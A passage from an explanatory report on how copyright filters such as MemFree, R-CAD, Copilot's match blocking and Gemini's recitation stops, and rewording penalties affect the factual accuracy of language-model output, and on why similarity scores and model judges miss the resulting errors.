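Similarity scores can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". Similarity to the original was 0.96 after changing this to "may very well be available" and 0.98 after negating the sentence. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" scored between 0.80 and 0.96 on three embedding models. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to models learning what a word means from the words around it, since opposites tend to occur in the same surroundings.

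Embedding similarity is also unreliable for numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of the 24 models, similarity between numbers depended more on how they looked than on their values, so 1848 can score as closer to 1148 than to 1901.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working check of this kind. The check was meant to flag a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tried 56 edits that changed the meaning, and the check flagged none of them. The lowest score was 0.83, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The check did worst on changed quantities and on instructions weakened from "must" to "should".

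An entailment model did not reliably distinguish faithful rewrites from altered ones. The chance that it ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one was 0.83 on one set of texts and 0.53 on a separately written set, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The sets were small, so these figures are rough.

Embeddings do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models distinguished them with scores between 0.79 and 0.90. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found that only some models could distinguish a negated sentence from one with harmless filler. But the overlap is rarely equal in real texts, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful rewrite may replace nearly every word.

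This is a bad property in a test of anti-copying rules. The similarity stays near 1 if a filter changes "signed in 1848" to "signed in 1849", but drops if the model rewords the whole sentence and keeps the year. A developer who tuned a filter to maximise this score would favour the false sentence over the accurate one.

### Human and model judges

People can recognise an unusual but correct paraphrase, and careful readers notice a missing "unless". But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree most on heavily reworded text. Durmus and colleagues asked annotators whether summary sentences were faithful to news articles. For one system whose summaries stayed close to the source, 95% of votes agreed with the majority, compared with about 70% for summaries in mostly new words. Five people answering yes or no at random would average 69%. Annotators need precise questions, such as "Does the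 answer give the correct year?", and should not know which answer came from the constrained model.

A *model judge* is a language model that reads an answer, usually with the source, and decides whether it is correct. Selvam and Ghosh tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. They changed one fact in a set of source passages, such as a name, a number, a date or a negation, and had models write answers from the altered passages. The judges then compared the answers with the original passages. They flagged 84.6% of the answers that had adopted the false fact, but only 66.7% of the answers that contained both the true and the false value. The judges caught errors in their own model's answers about as well as in the other models' answers.

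Errors that the judge misses can distort a paired test. In the invented example, 100 answers were wrong without the filter and 127 with it. If the judge caught 84.6% of the errors in both groups, the measured loss would be about 2.3 points instead of 2.7. If the filter's errors were subtler and the judge caught only 66.7% of the errors in the filtered answers, it would find about 85 errors in each group, and the test would show no loss.

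Some kinds of damage are particularly hard for judges to detect. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested rewrites that turned hearsay into fact. A judge missed 14 of 20 misleading ones, often explaining that the "core fact" had survived. A larger model did somewhat better. In 2025, Gharsallah and colleagues corrupted correct answers in four steps, for example by moving the Declaration of Independence from July to August 1776 and then to 1781. Methods that checked one claim at a time tracked the growing damage better than judges that gave an overall verdict, though newer judges may do better.

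Judges can also be too strict. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 often rejected claims just because they rounded a number until the researchers changed its instructions.

Other studies report that judges agree closely with people. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared a judge with three annotators on 240 examples involving negated questions and found that its verdicts closely tracked theirs. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), a judge agreed almost perfectly with humans about accuracy, with a kappa of 0.936 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That figure came from a sample of 100 and excluded the cases on which the two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Both studies used questions about specific facts, so it was fairly clear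 what to check. A long rewritten passage is harder to check because any qualification in the original might have been lost.

A tester can find out how far to trust a judge by planting errors of the kind the constraint is likely to cause and counting how many the judge catches. For names, dates and doses, an exact check is usually safer.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

A filter that never intervenes has a net factual loss of zero, and a weak filter will nearly always look harmless. A fair test is therefore a *matched comparison* of methods at settings where they enforce their constraints equally well. The watermark in the perplexity table caused a loss of 12.9 points at a strength where software recognised 90% of the marked texts, but only 2.1 points where it recognised half.

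He and colleagues applied this idea to copying. They measured how much text models reproduced from copyrighted novels, using a scale where the unprotected model scores 0% and a model trained only on openly licensed text scores 100%. They compared methods only at settings that scored at least 75%. For one pair of models, the share of supported claims was 0.37 with MemFree, which blocks copied word sequences, and 0.44 with TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words from a smaller model. Their own method reached 0.53.

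Telling the model not to copy preserved its usefulness but barely reduced copying, and never reached the 75% threshold. Without that threshold, the instruction would have looked like one of the best methods.

Their match is only approximate. A setting that removes 76% of the copying and one that removes 95% both qualify, and the stricter one may have lost more facts. They also measured copying on novels and facts on biographies, so the comparison is fair only if each method is about equally strict on both.

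Enforcement should be measured by something other than the filter's own rule, because text can obey the rule and still be a copy. Wei and colleagues found that a model under MemFree often produced copies that passed the filter because of a misspelling or an extra space. They therefore used eight measures of similarity, including some that recognise near-copies. One of the eight was embedding similarity, but it can count a faithful paraphrase as partly copied.

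### Rare errors and filters that never act

A standard benchmark may never activate the constraint. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it scored 48.2 both with and without the MemFree filter. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which is too short for the filter to block. On questions about protected news articles that the system had placed in the prompt, the filter lowered the model's answer F1 from 53.9 to 47.3.

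Even a test on the protected material can fail to show the damage. The same study examined R-CAD, a method that looks up a protected text and lowers the probability of the words that text makes more likely. The method falls back on ordinary decoding when it finds no close match. On questions about memorised news articles, F1 was 40.5 both with and without R-CAD. When the researchers made sure the method found the protected article every time, F1 fell to 5.7.

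Testers should record whether the constraint changed each answer, then report how often it did and how much meaning those answers lost. An average over all answers includes the ones the constraint left alone, so it can make the loss look small. If a filter changes 2% of answers and ruins half of those, only 1% of all answers are ruined, but a user whose answer triggers the filter has a one-in-two chance of getting a bad one.

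Averages also treat all errors alike. A wrong publication date and a tenfold overdose each count as one wrong answer. Serious errors may also be too rare to appear in a test. If 1,000 pairs contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound of 3/n. A service that answers a million such questions a day could then make up to about 3,000 serious errors daily. A tester will find more of these errors by choosing questions that force the filter to act on wording with no good substitute, such as a dose or a contract clause in a protected text, than by picking questions at random.

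## Filters that block copied word sequences

The most direct way to stop a model from copying is to list the protected word sequences and reject any token that would complete one. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter, MemFree, in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* to show that even a perfect block on exact copying lets near copies through. Later researchers have used MemFree as the standard filter to test against.

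### How MemFree chooses a token

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the *blocklist* is the set of n-grams that the output may not contain. The developer builds the blocklist by splitting the protected texts into overlapping n-grams. With n = 10, the first n-gram of an article covers tokens 1 to 10, the second covers tokens 2 to 11, and so on.

While the model writes, the software joins the model's most probable next token to the nine tokens before it and looks up this ten-token run in the blocklist. If the run is listed, the software rejects the token and tries the next most probable one until a token passes. It doesn't need to look further back because it has already checked every earlier run. When the software samples tokens, it masks the forbidden ones first.

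Suppose a sentence in a protected article reads "After months of talks the treaty was signed in 1848", with one token per word. The filter rejects only "1848", because that word would complete a blocked sequence, so the model continues with "1849" or "the" instead.

The new token also lets the model resume copying, because no run that includes "1849" occurs in the article. The filter cannot find another true match until that token has dropped out of the last ten. A model that keeps following the article therefore has to change only one token in ten. Ippolito and colleagues found that most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes. The filter blocks whichever token would complete a matching run of ten, whether it is a comma or a dose.

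MemFree avoids a problem with a simpler design, in which the system discards a copied answer and runs the model again. If the model gives a memorised passage a very high probability, every new attempt may reproduce it, and the user gets nothing. MemFree always produces some text, but it forces the model to use less probable wording.

### Bloom filters and false matches

Ippolito and colleagues wanted to block copying from the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes. Software cannot search that much text at every token, so they stored the blocklist in a *Bloom filter*, a compact structure for testing whether an item is in a collection.

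A Bloom filter represents a list of n-grams as a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions. Each function turns the n-gram into a random-looking number, which is always the same for the same input, and the software sets the bit at that position in the row to 1. To test an n-gram, it computes the same positions and checks their bits. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is not on the list. If all are 1, it is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits. The filter therefore never misses a listed n-gram, but it sometimes reports a match for an unlisted one, which is called a *false positive*.

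For N entries and a false-positive rate f, the filter needs −N ln f / (ln 2)² bits. At a rate of 1%, it uses about 9.6 bits for each n-gram, whatever its length. To save more space, the researchers listed only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models memorise repeated text most often. This filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for one listing every 10-gram.

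The software makes at least one test for every token, so even a 1% rate of false matches affects most long answers. An answer of 300 tokens contains 291 runs of ten, so on average about three of them match falsely, and the chance of at least one false match is about 95%. Each false match blocks the model's preferred token in a passage that nobody has protected. The hash functions give the same result every time, so a harmless phrase that matches once will match for every user.

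False positives also affect how to interpret the study's high match rates. Ippolito and colleagues counted how many reference answers in standard tests contained a blocked 10-gram. They found one in 86.8% of the validation examples for summarising arXiv papers, 88.6% for American bills and 92.3% for medical papers from PubMed. But only 1.4% of the individual 10-grams in the arXiv summaries matched, compared with the 1% expected from false positives alone. In a collection of restaurant descriptions, 88.9% of examples had a match, although the share of matching 10-grams was 1.0%, the same as the false positive rate.

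The share was higher for the bills, at 3.0%, and some of their matches were titles such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". A model can usually paraphrase when it summarizes a bill, but it can't reword the title of an Act. All these figures describe a worst case. They measure the share of reference texts that a filtered model could not reproduce exactly, not how many answers would become wrong.

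The value of n has to be high enough to allow everyday phrases but low enough to block recognisable passages. The researchers chose ten after looking at examples, and called it conservative. It is even stricter in other languages, because the models' vocabulary was built for English and split foreign words into many pieces. In German news summaries, "für verfassungswidrig" (roughly "unconstitutional") was long enough to be blocked. In one Russian test, 42.9% of all 10-grams matched.

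### What models write when a token is blocked

MemFree blocked nearly all the word-for-word copying it was designed to block. GPT-Neo 6B, an open model trained on the Pile, had memorised more than 12,000 of the test passages, but it reproduced only four with the filter on. Those four were not on the filter's list because they occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

The filtered text often stayed very close to the original. The models inserted spelling mistakes, changed punctuation and spacing, or used a synonym such as "&" for "and". Similarity to the original stayed around 0.6 for models of every size on BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1. In 0.16% of cases, the filter raised the similarity by more than 0.1.

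Wei and colleagues describe an example in which the changes affected the facts. They gave Llama 2 7B a news report about a tropical storm near Belize and had it continue the text.

| In the article | With MemFree |
|---|---|
| "forecast to dump up to 10 inches" | "forecast dump up to 15inches" |
| "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season begins Sunday" | "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season begin on Sunday" |
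| "up to 16 named storms" | "up to 15 named storm" |
| "Category 3 or above" | "Category 2 or" |
| "Cabo Catoche" | "Cape Catoche" |

Without the filter, the model gave the correct rainfall, year, number of storms and category. Two of the wrong figures come from elsewhere in the article, which mentions 15 inches in isolated areas and a rival forecast of 15 storms. When the filter rejected the right number, a nearby number was the next best fit.

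A reader would notice that "200" is missing a digit. "15 named storm" is more dangerous because the reader can see the mistake in the noun but not the one in the number. The passage is also still a near copy that follows the article sentence by sentence and keeps most of its wording. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

Filtering seems to damage numbers in particular ways because models write them in several tokens, and losing one changes the value. In another continuation, about maternal deaths in Peru, the filtered model wrote of "240 deaths per 00,00 births". The same thing happened in a test unrelated to protected text, which asked how much a company had spent on software if it invested $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next. Llama 2 answered $12,000 without the filter and "$12,00" with it. The blocklist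 held only news articles or book chapters, so the filter had either made a false match or found the same short run of tokens in one of them. The model that graded the answers lowered the score only from 10 to 9.

### How much accuracy the filter costs

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark called CoTaEval to measure both copying and factual knowledge. For the news half, they put 1,000 CNN articles on a blocklist. They tested copying by giving the model the opening of an article and comparing its continuation with the original on eight similarity scores. They tested factual knowledge with 500 questions about the blocked articles, scored by answer F1, and another set about news articles not on the list.

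The *win rate* summarises the eight scores as the chance that a method's output is less similar to the original than the output of another method picked at random. A higher rate means less copying. The rate depends on which other methods are compared, which is why the unfiltered model doesn't score zero.

These are the results for Llama 2 7B with the article supplied in its prompt:

| Setting | Win rate | F1, blocked articles | F1, other articles |
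|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24.2% | 53.9 ± 2.9 | 55.8 ± 2.8 |
| MemFree, n = 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 ± 2.8 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| MemFree, n = 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 ± 2.9 | 55.8 ± 2.8 |
| MemFree, n = 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 ± 2.9 | 55.8 ± 2.8 |

At n = 6 the filter lowered the score by 6.6 points, about an eighth, and the two intervals do not overlap. At n = 12 it lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, but it also stopped less copying. This does not show that twelve is a safe setting, because the answers to these questions are mostly short and few of them contain a run of twelve tokens for the filter to act on, whereas a long summary has many more.

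F1 also doesn't distinguish misspellings from factual errors. "Huricanes" counts as a wrong word just as a wrong year does, although readers can still understand it. Some of the 6.6 points therefore come from misspellings, but the published scores don't show how many.

Larger and newer models also scored lower on blocked articles. At n = 6, F1 fell from 59.5 ± 3.0 to 51.4 ± 2.8 for Llama 2 70B and from 62.9 ± 2.9 to 55.9 ± 2.8 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On unblocked articles, all three models lost between 1.9 and 2.7 points. Each of these losses is within the margin of error, but losses in all three models are what one would expect if false positives and shared phrases were triggering the filter.

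The trade-off was worse for memorised text. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the articles and left them out of the prompt, MemFree lowered F1 from 40.5 ± 1.5 to 36.2 ± 1.4 and raised the win rate only from 19.6% to 24.8%.

Still, a filter that acts only on matches does far less harm than one that disturbs everything. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the scores of the most probable tokens, at a strength chosen to stop about as much copying as MemFree. The win rates were 46.8% for noise and 45.7% for MemFree, but F1 with noise was 19.1 ± 2.4, and 10.2 on the other articles.

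An instruction not to violate copyright did better on this test than in the work by He and colleagues. With the article in the prompt, Llama 2 7B kept an F1 of 54.3 ± 2.9 and reached a win rate of 59.1%, often by declining to continue the text. But the instruction failed unpredictably. In one case the model copied the same 154 consecutive words with and without it. On memorised articles, the instruction cut F1 to 33.4 ± 2.0. Four methods of retraining the model to forget the articles cut F1 further, to between 16.9 and 28.3.

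### Lowering the score of whatever the article supports

MemFree compares tokens and ignores what they mean. R-CAD, short for *reversed context-aware decoding*, runs the model twice at each step, once with the closest protected text in the prompt and once without, and then computes new scores:

(1 + α) × score without the text − α × score with the text

The number α sets how strongly the formula penalizes tokens that the article makes more likely, which can include correct facts. Suppose that without the article, the model gives "1848" a probability of 0.5, "1849" 0.4 and one other token 0.1. With the article in its prompt, these become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. At α = 1, the formula squares each first probability, divides it by the second and rescales the results. The probability of the correct year, 1848, falls to 1.5%, and that of 1849 rises to 93%. The article supports the date as strongly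 as it supports its own phrasing, so the formula penalizes both.

That explains why F1 fell to 5.7 ± 1.0 at α = 3 when the method found the protected article every time. Lower values of α helped only a little, giving 8.3 ± 1.2 at α = 2 and 14.9 ± 1.6 at α = 1. The baseline for all three scores is 40.5, from the memorisation test, because the method was not run with articles supplied in the prompt. R-CAD also roughly halved writing speed.

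*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on articles from the New York Times and CNN. Answer F1 with R-CAD matched the unfiltered score to one decimal place on both collections. The most likely reason is again that R-CAD never acted on these questions. On longer continuations, where it did act, it sometimes ran words together ("windsstrengthened") or produced strings that are not words.

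### Long names

Some sequences are long enough to trigger a filter and have no acceptable substitute. Zhang and colleagues found a 62-character example in the CNN articles, "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". In their strictest test, they counted any match of more than 50 characters as risky, so an answer would fail just by naming the church.

The easiest way to shorten the name is to drop "Fundamentalist". The result has 47 characters and passes the filter, but it names a different and much larger church. An abbreviation such as FLDS would be accurate, but only readers who already know it would understand it. A token filter leaves even fewer options, because it acts when the model has already written most of the name and can change only the end.

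Names are common among the phrases that filters catch. Ippolito and colleagues examined the reference answers to three sets of questions and found that few were as long as ten tokens. Among those that were, between 5.9% and 10.6% of the 10-grams matched the blocklist, far above the 1% expected by accident. Their examples include the football club "Paris Saint-Germain F.C." and the "Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando", the art academy in Madrid. When a question asks for a name, blocking that name removes the whole answer.

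They suggest using a larger n for factual tasks or leaving sources such as Wikipedia and legal documents off the blocklist. A lower false-positive rate would also reduce accidental matches. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes only about 50% more memory, but it wouldn't help with the church's name, which does occur in the protected article. Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, BloomScrub, in which a model rewrites the flagged passages and can keep such a name.

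### Results on newer models

GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 date from 2021 to 2024, and current models write far better. So far, though, there is only limited evidence that a stronger model, when blocked, would find a good paraphrase where Llama 2 produced a misspelling.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemFree on Llama 3.1 8B and measured smaller losses than the earlier benchmark had. F1 fell from 47.9% to 45.0% on the New York Times articles and from 27.7% to 25.8% on the CNN articles. The longest passage shared with an original shrank from 126 words to 18 for the Times articles, but only from 64 to 30 for the CNN articles. The smaller losses may be due more to the questions and settings than to the model, since the two studies differ in both.

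The most recent test is less encouraging. He et al. applied MemFree to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, with values of n from 3 to 10. They paired each model with two openly licensed reference models, for six comparisons in total. MemFree reached the 75% threshold described earlier in only one. In that one, a language model used as a judge rated the fluency of MemFree's text 3.18 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for the researchers' own method. R-CAD reached the threshold in four comparisons, and in those, 36% to 46% of the claims in its biographies were supported.

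Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, is the newest model in that study. All three models were base models, which lack the instruction-following training that commercial assistants receive. To run these filters, researchers need the probability of every token, which companies rarely share with outsiders for their best models. It is therefore not known how a leading model of 2026 would behave under MemFree.

### Filters in commercial products

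The filters that companies describe in their own documentation work differently. They withhold text and don't replace single words.

GitHub's Copilot has the best-documented filter of this kind. In June 2022 GitHub introduced an option to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). According to its current documentation, GitHub compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of the surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on its site. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot discards a match or shows it with links to the original files and the name of any licence found. Some of GitHub's products can't block matches and provide references instead.

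A reference doesn't change a suggestion's meaning, and a discarded suggestion can't mislead anyone. GitHub puts matches at under 1% of suggestions, so the filter rarely acts. Its threshold is much longer than MemFree's ten tokens, which come to about 40 characters by the rule of thumb that an English token has about four, though code divides up differently. The longer threshold lets shorter copies through.

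Google's Gemini can stop in the middle of an answer. Its developer interface reports the reason, which may be safety, the length limit or "recitation". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains recitation as a sign that the output "may resemble certain data".

These filters can block text that the user has every right to see. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the developer of a legal assistant complains that Gemini 3 Flash kept breaking off while summarising contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded themselves, and that the users saw a general error message. Another developer reports in *Gemeni 2.5 models* that two earlier versions returned nothing when they used web search, which is meant to keep answers accurate. These two reports don't show how often this happens.

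Both developers knew that text was missing. But if an application displays the unfinished answer without a warning, it could mislead users. For example, a summary of a lease might say that the tenant may leave early but end before giving the penalty for doing so.

The usual fix can also make wrong facts more likely again. Google recommends raising the temperature when a response is stopped for recitation, but this affects the whole answer. In the earlier treaty example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would increase the probability of the wrong year, "1849", from 3% to about 8%.

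## Errors that appear when a text must be put in other words

A filter like MemFree acts only when a copied passage reaches a set length. A developer can also ask for new wording throughout, for example by telling an assistant to summarise an article in its own words. The model then has to restate every fact, even those the article already states as plainly as possible, and each restatement may introduce an error.

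Most of the evidence comes from research on automatic summaries. A summary is *extractive* if it consists of phrases copied from the source and *abstractive* if it uses new ones. *Abstractiveness* is how much a text's wording differs from that of its source.

### A penalty on copied fragments

*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers had BART, a summarisation model with about 400 million parameters (tiny by current standards), summarise the same news articles several times, and changed only how strongly the software discouraged copying.

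The software finds every run of words that the summary shares with the article and multiplies the summary's probability by a factor for each run:

factor = 2^(−length² / h²)

The setting h is the length of a copied run at which the factor equals one half. At h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the summary's probability, a run of eight cuts it to a sixteenth, and a run of ten cuts it to about 1.3% of its original value. Ten copied words scattered one at a time would cut it only to 65%. Dreyer and colleagues squared the length so that a long run would be penalised more than the same number of scattered words, because a reader can recognise a ten-word run as the article's own wording.

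BART writes one token at a time, so the software applies part of the penalty at each step. It multiplies the probability of the word that extends a copied run to length l by 2^(−(2l − 1)/h²). At h = 4, this factor is 0.74 for the fourth word and 0.44 for the tenth, whereas a ten-word MemFree filter would reduce the tenth word's probability to zero. The correct word can therefore remain the most probable if it starts well ahead of the alternatives. If "1848" in the treaty sentence were the tenth copied word, its score would fall from 0.92 to about 0.40, still far above the 0.03 of "1849". At h = 2, it would fall to 0.034, almost the same as the score for "1849".

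BART also uses beam search, which keeps several partial summaries at once and drops the lower-scoring ones as it goes. A version that reworded the start of the sentence can outscore one that copied it, so the model is less likely to reach the date with no good way to finish. The researchers could also invert the factor to reward copying.

They measured the result with a score called MINT:

MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ and lcsr

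Here p₁ is the share of the summary's single words that occur in the article, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. The last term, lcsr, is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the summary.

A middling MINT score can mean a light edit. In one of the paper's examples, a 15-word sentence about a court changes only two words, "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that", and copies the rest. The five terms are 87%, 71%, 54%, 33% and 87%. Their harmonic mean is about 58%, so MINT is about 42%, ignoring a small smoothing adjustment.

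### What the penalty did to accuracy

Dreyer and colleagues trained versions of BART on different collections of news summaries and tested 17 combinations of training data and penalty. People judged 600 summaries for each combination, or 10,200 in all. The table gives the share judged factual, with MINT in brackets.

| Training data | Reward for copying | No constraint | Mild penalty (h = 4) | Strong penalty (h = 2) |
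|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8% (9.7) | 91.2% (17.6) | 87.0% (43.5) | 76.7% (70.8) |
| Multi-News | 82.2% (26.8) | 73.5% (37.0) | 68.5% (56.1) | 53.5% (76.2) |
| XSum | 51.7% (74.5) | 45.3% (80.8) | 43.7% (84.0) | 40.7% (88.3) |

Accuracy fell at every step in every row. On CNN/Daily Mail, the mild penalty more than doubled the MINT score and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, while the strong penalty lowered it by 14.5. With 600 judgements, each percentage has a margin of error of two to four points, so the small drops are less certain than the large ones. When the researchers had one set of 600 judged twice, several weeks apart, the results were 91.2% and 92.0%.

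"Factual" here means consistent with the article. Three crowd workers compared one randomly chosen sentence per summary with the nine most similar sentences from the source. Only about 15% of applicants had passed the qualifying test for this work. The shortcut seems to have worked, since the results correlated at 0.88 with those of professional news editors who had read the full summaries and articles. The percentages are therefore rates per sentence. If errors occurred independently, 91.2% per sentence would leave about 76% of three-sentence summaries free of errors, and 76.7% would leave about 45%.

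In one example, an article reported that a giant panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington had made its debut on a Wednesday, in a five-minute live stream, because the pandemic had closed the zoo. Two summaries, with MINT scores of 46.1% and 67.2%, kept the sentence about the debut nearly unchanged and were correct. The third, at 79.5%, said the cub was born that Wednesday and added that "the live-streamed birth lasted just five minutes". This summary kept the animal, the day, the live stream and the five minutes but changed the event that connected them, so a check on names and numbers would not catch the error.

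How much accuracy fell with rewording also depended on the model's training data. A ten-point increase in MINT score lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points on CNN/Daily Mail and about 5.1 on Multi-News. At a MINT score of 50%, accuracy on the trend lines was 84.4% for CNN/Daily Mail, 68.9% for Multi-News and 56.7% for XSum. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source text. The source text often lacks details found in the summary, so the model learns to supply details of its own. A second Multi-News model, trained on sources cut to 500 words instead of 800, was less accurate for a similar reason, at 66.5% without a penalty.

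Readers did not mark the summaries down for their errors. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found the mildly penalised summary more informative in 46.5% of judgements and the unconstrained one in 36.5%. A developer who relied only on readers' preferences would have chosen the less accurate version.

### Systems that copy more look more faithful

A summary made of copied sentences rarely misstates its source, so a method can appear to improve accuracy just by making the model copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues built a control for this in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), working at the same time as Dreyer and colleagues.

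Researchers sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, into four groups by *coverage*, the share of a summary's words that occur in the source, and trained one copy of BART on each group. The model trained on the most reworded headlines had a coverage of 50.3%, and human annotators judged its summaries faithful 71.8% of the time. The model trained on the most copied headlines had a coverage of 86.9% and was judged faithful 89.2% of the time. A curve through all four models shows how much faithfulness a system can gain from copying alone, so a system has to score above the curve to show a real improvement.

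Two published methods for reducing errors failed this test on headlines. Loss Truncation, which drops the training examples a model predicts least well, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. DAE, which trains only on words that an automatic checker accepts, raised it to 86.3%. Both also increased copying, and the curve is higher at the same coverage, at roughly 87.8% and 87.5% respectively. On a second collection, of how-to articles, DAE scored above the curve.

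Ladhak and colleagues then tried to reduce copying and increase faithfulness at the same time. They had all four models write a summary, scored each one with a checker trained on human judgements, and kept the most reworded summary that passed. On headlines, coverage fell from 76.1% to 64.6% and faithfulness rose from 83.3% to 84.2%. On how-to articles, coverage fell from 82.8% to 78.7% and faithfulness rose from 86.9% to 87.8%. With only 200 articles in each test, a gain of under one point could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that selection reduced copying without measurably reducing faithfulness.

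When human judgements replaced the checker, the chosen headlines were faithful 98.0% of the time, at a coverage of 63.6%. The faithfulness figure is inflated because the same judgements were used to pick the headlines and to score them. Still, it suggests that one of the four versions was usually both reworded and faithful, and that the hard part was identifying that version.

Dreyer and colleagues dealt with the same problem by averaging accuracy and MINT, with double weight on accuracy. I would be wary of that score for anyone who mainly needs the facts, because the strongly penalised CNN/Daily Mail summaries score 74.7 and the unconstrained ones 66.7, although far more of the unconstrained ones are factual.

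### Whether newer models show the same pattern

BART is far weaker than any current assistant, and a stronger model might reword a text without introducing errors. Most of the newer studies instead make models copy more and check whether they make fewer mistakes.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, began with 839 questions that six models had answered from supplied documents. Annotators had marked the words in each answer that the documents didn't support. The models that copied more from the documents used fewer unsupported words, but the models also differed in many other ways.

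They then used prompts to test copying directly. One prompt asked for an ordinary answer with citations. Another had the model select relevant sentences and order them without changing them, and a third let it add short linking phrases between copied passages. The table gives average faithfulness, from 0 to 100, as scored by two automatic checkers on three sets of questions.

| Model | Ordinary answer with citations | Copied sentences | Copied passages with new links |
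|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.4 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.6 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 74.6 | 91.0 | 80.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as the Llama model, yet it gained at least as much from copying. But part of the gain may come from how the checkers score copied text. Ladhak and colleagues found that three automatic measures of faithfulness rose with copying, and a checker is very unlikely to mark a sentence as unfaithful when it appears word for word in the source.

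The results were more mixed when a model judge compared answers in pairs. It rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, copied sentences scored 1573 and the better of two ordinary prompts scored 1477. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were practically tied at 1542 and 1536. With both models, copied passages with new linking phrases came last, at about 1390, and did worst on false claims of cause and effect. A linking phrase such as "as a result" can add a causal claim that is not in the source.

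Two other studies are consistent with this. *BLooP* (2026) describes a decoding method that nudges a Llama model towards word pairs from the source. Human and automatic evaluations both found the summaries more faithful, and people found them just as readable. But the summaries contained less new wording. The model used only 2.0% of the new words in the reference summaries, down from 4.0%. *HALoGEN* (2025) classified the errors that the more capable models it tested made in summaries. Of these errors, 83% came from mishandling the supplied text, as BART did with the panda, and 17% from adding a fact from outside it.

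So the link between copying and faithfulness did not disappear with BART. It is still unknown how much faithfulness a leading model of 2026 loses as it copies less, because none of these experiments forced such a model to avoid its source's wording. It may lose very little on an ordinary news story.

Copying, however, passes on the source's mistakes. Long and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer copied answers, using just 365 examples. On questions whose documents contained deliberately false statements, the model then gave the document's answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best rival method. These answers count as successes on the benchmark, but they would mislead a user who wanted the truth.

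### Tortured phrases

Authors who reword copied text to get it past plagiarism checks have created a large natural experiment. Their rewording has produced the tortured phrases mentioned earlier, such as "counterfeit consciousness".

Cabanac and colleagues fed correct terms into Spinbot, a free rewriting website, to see where the odd phrases they had found in journals might come from, and it reproduced those phrases. Spinbot replaces words with synonyms and gives different results each time. It once turned "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" into "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals". The proverb is still recognisable, but a reader is unlikely to work out that "arbitrary timberland" means "random forest", a statistical method.

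Some errors are harder to spot. One logistics paper expanded UPS, the parcel company, to "Uninterruptible Power Supply" and CNN, a convolutional neural network, to "Cable News Network". Both are real names in good English. The paper also contained a rewritten summary of a study on sorting Turkish tweets. The summary kept all five accuracy figures but reduced the study's main finding, that sorting worked better within a single business sector than on tweets in general, to a statement that the method was "moderately effective".

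Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, reports nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each, such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer, "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure and "lactose bigotry" for lactose intolerance. IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 conference papers over such phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). One used "savvy lattices" for smart grids and "shrewd homes" for smart homes.

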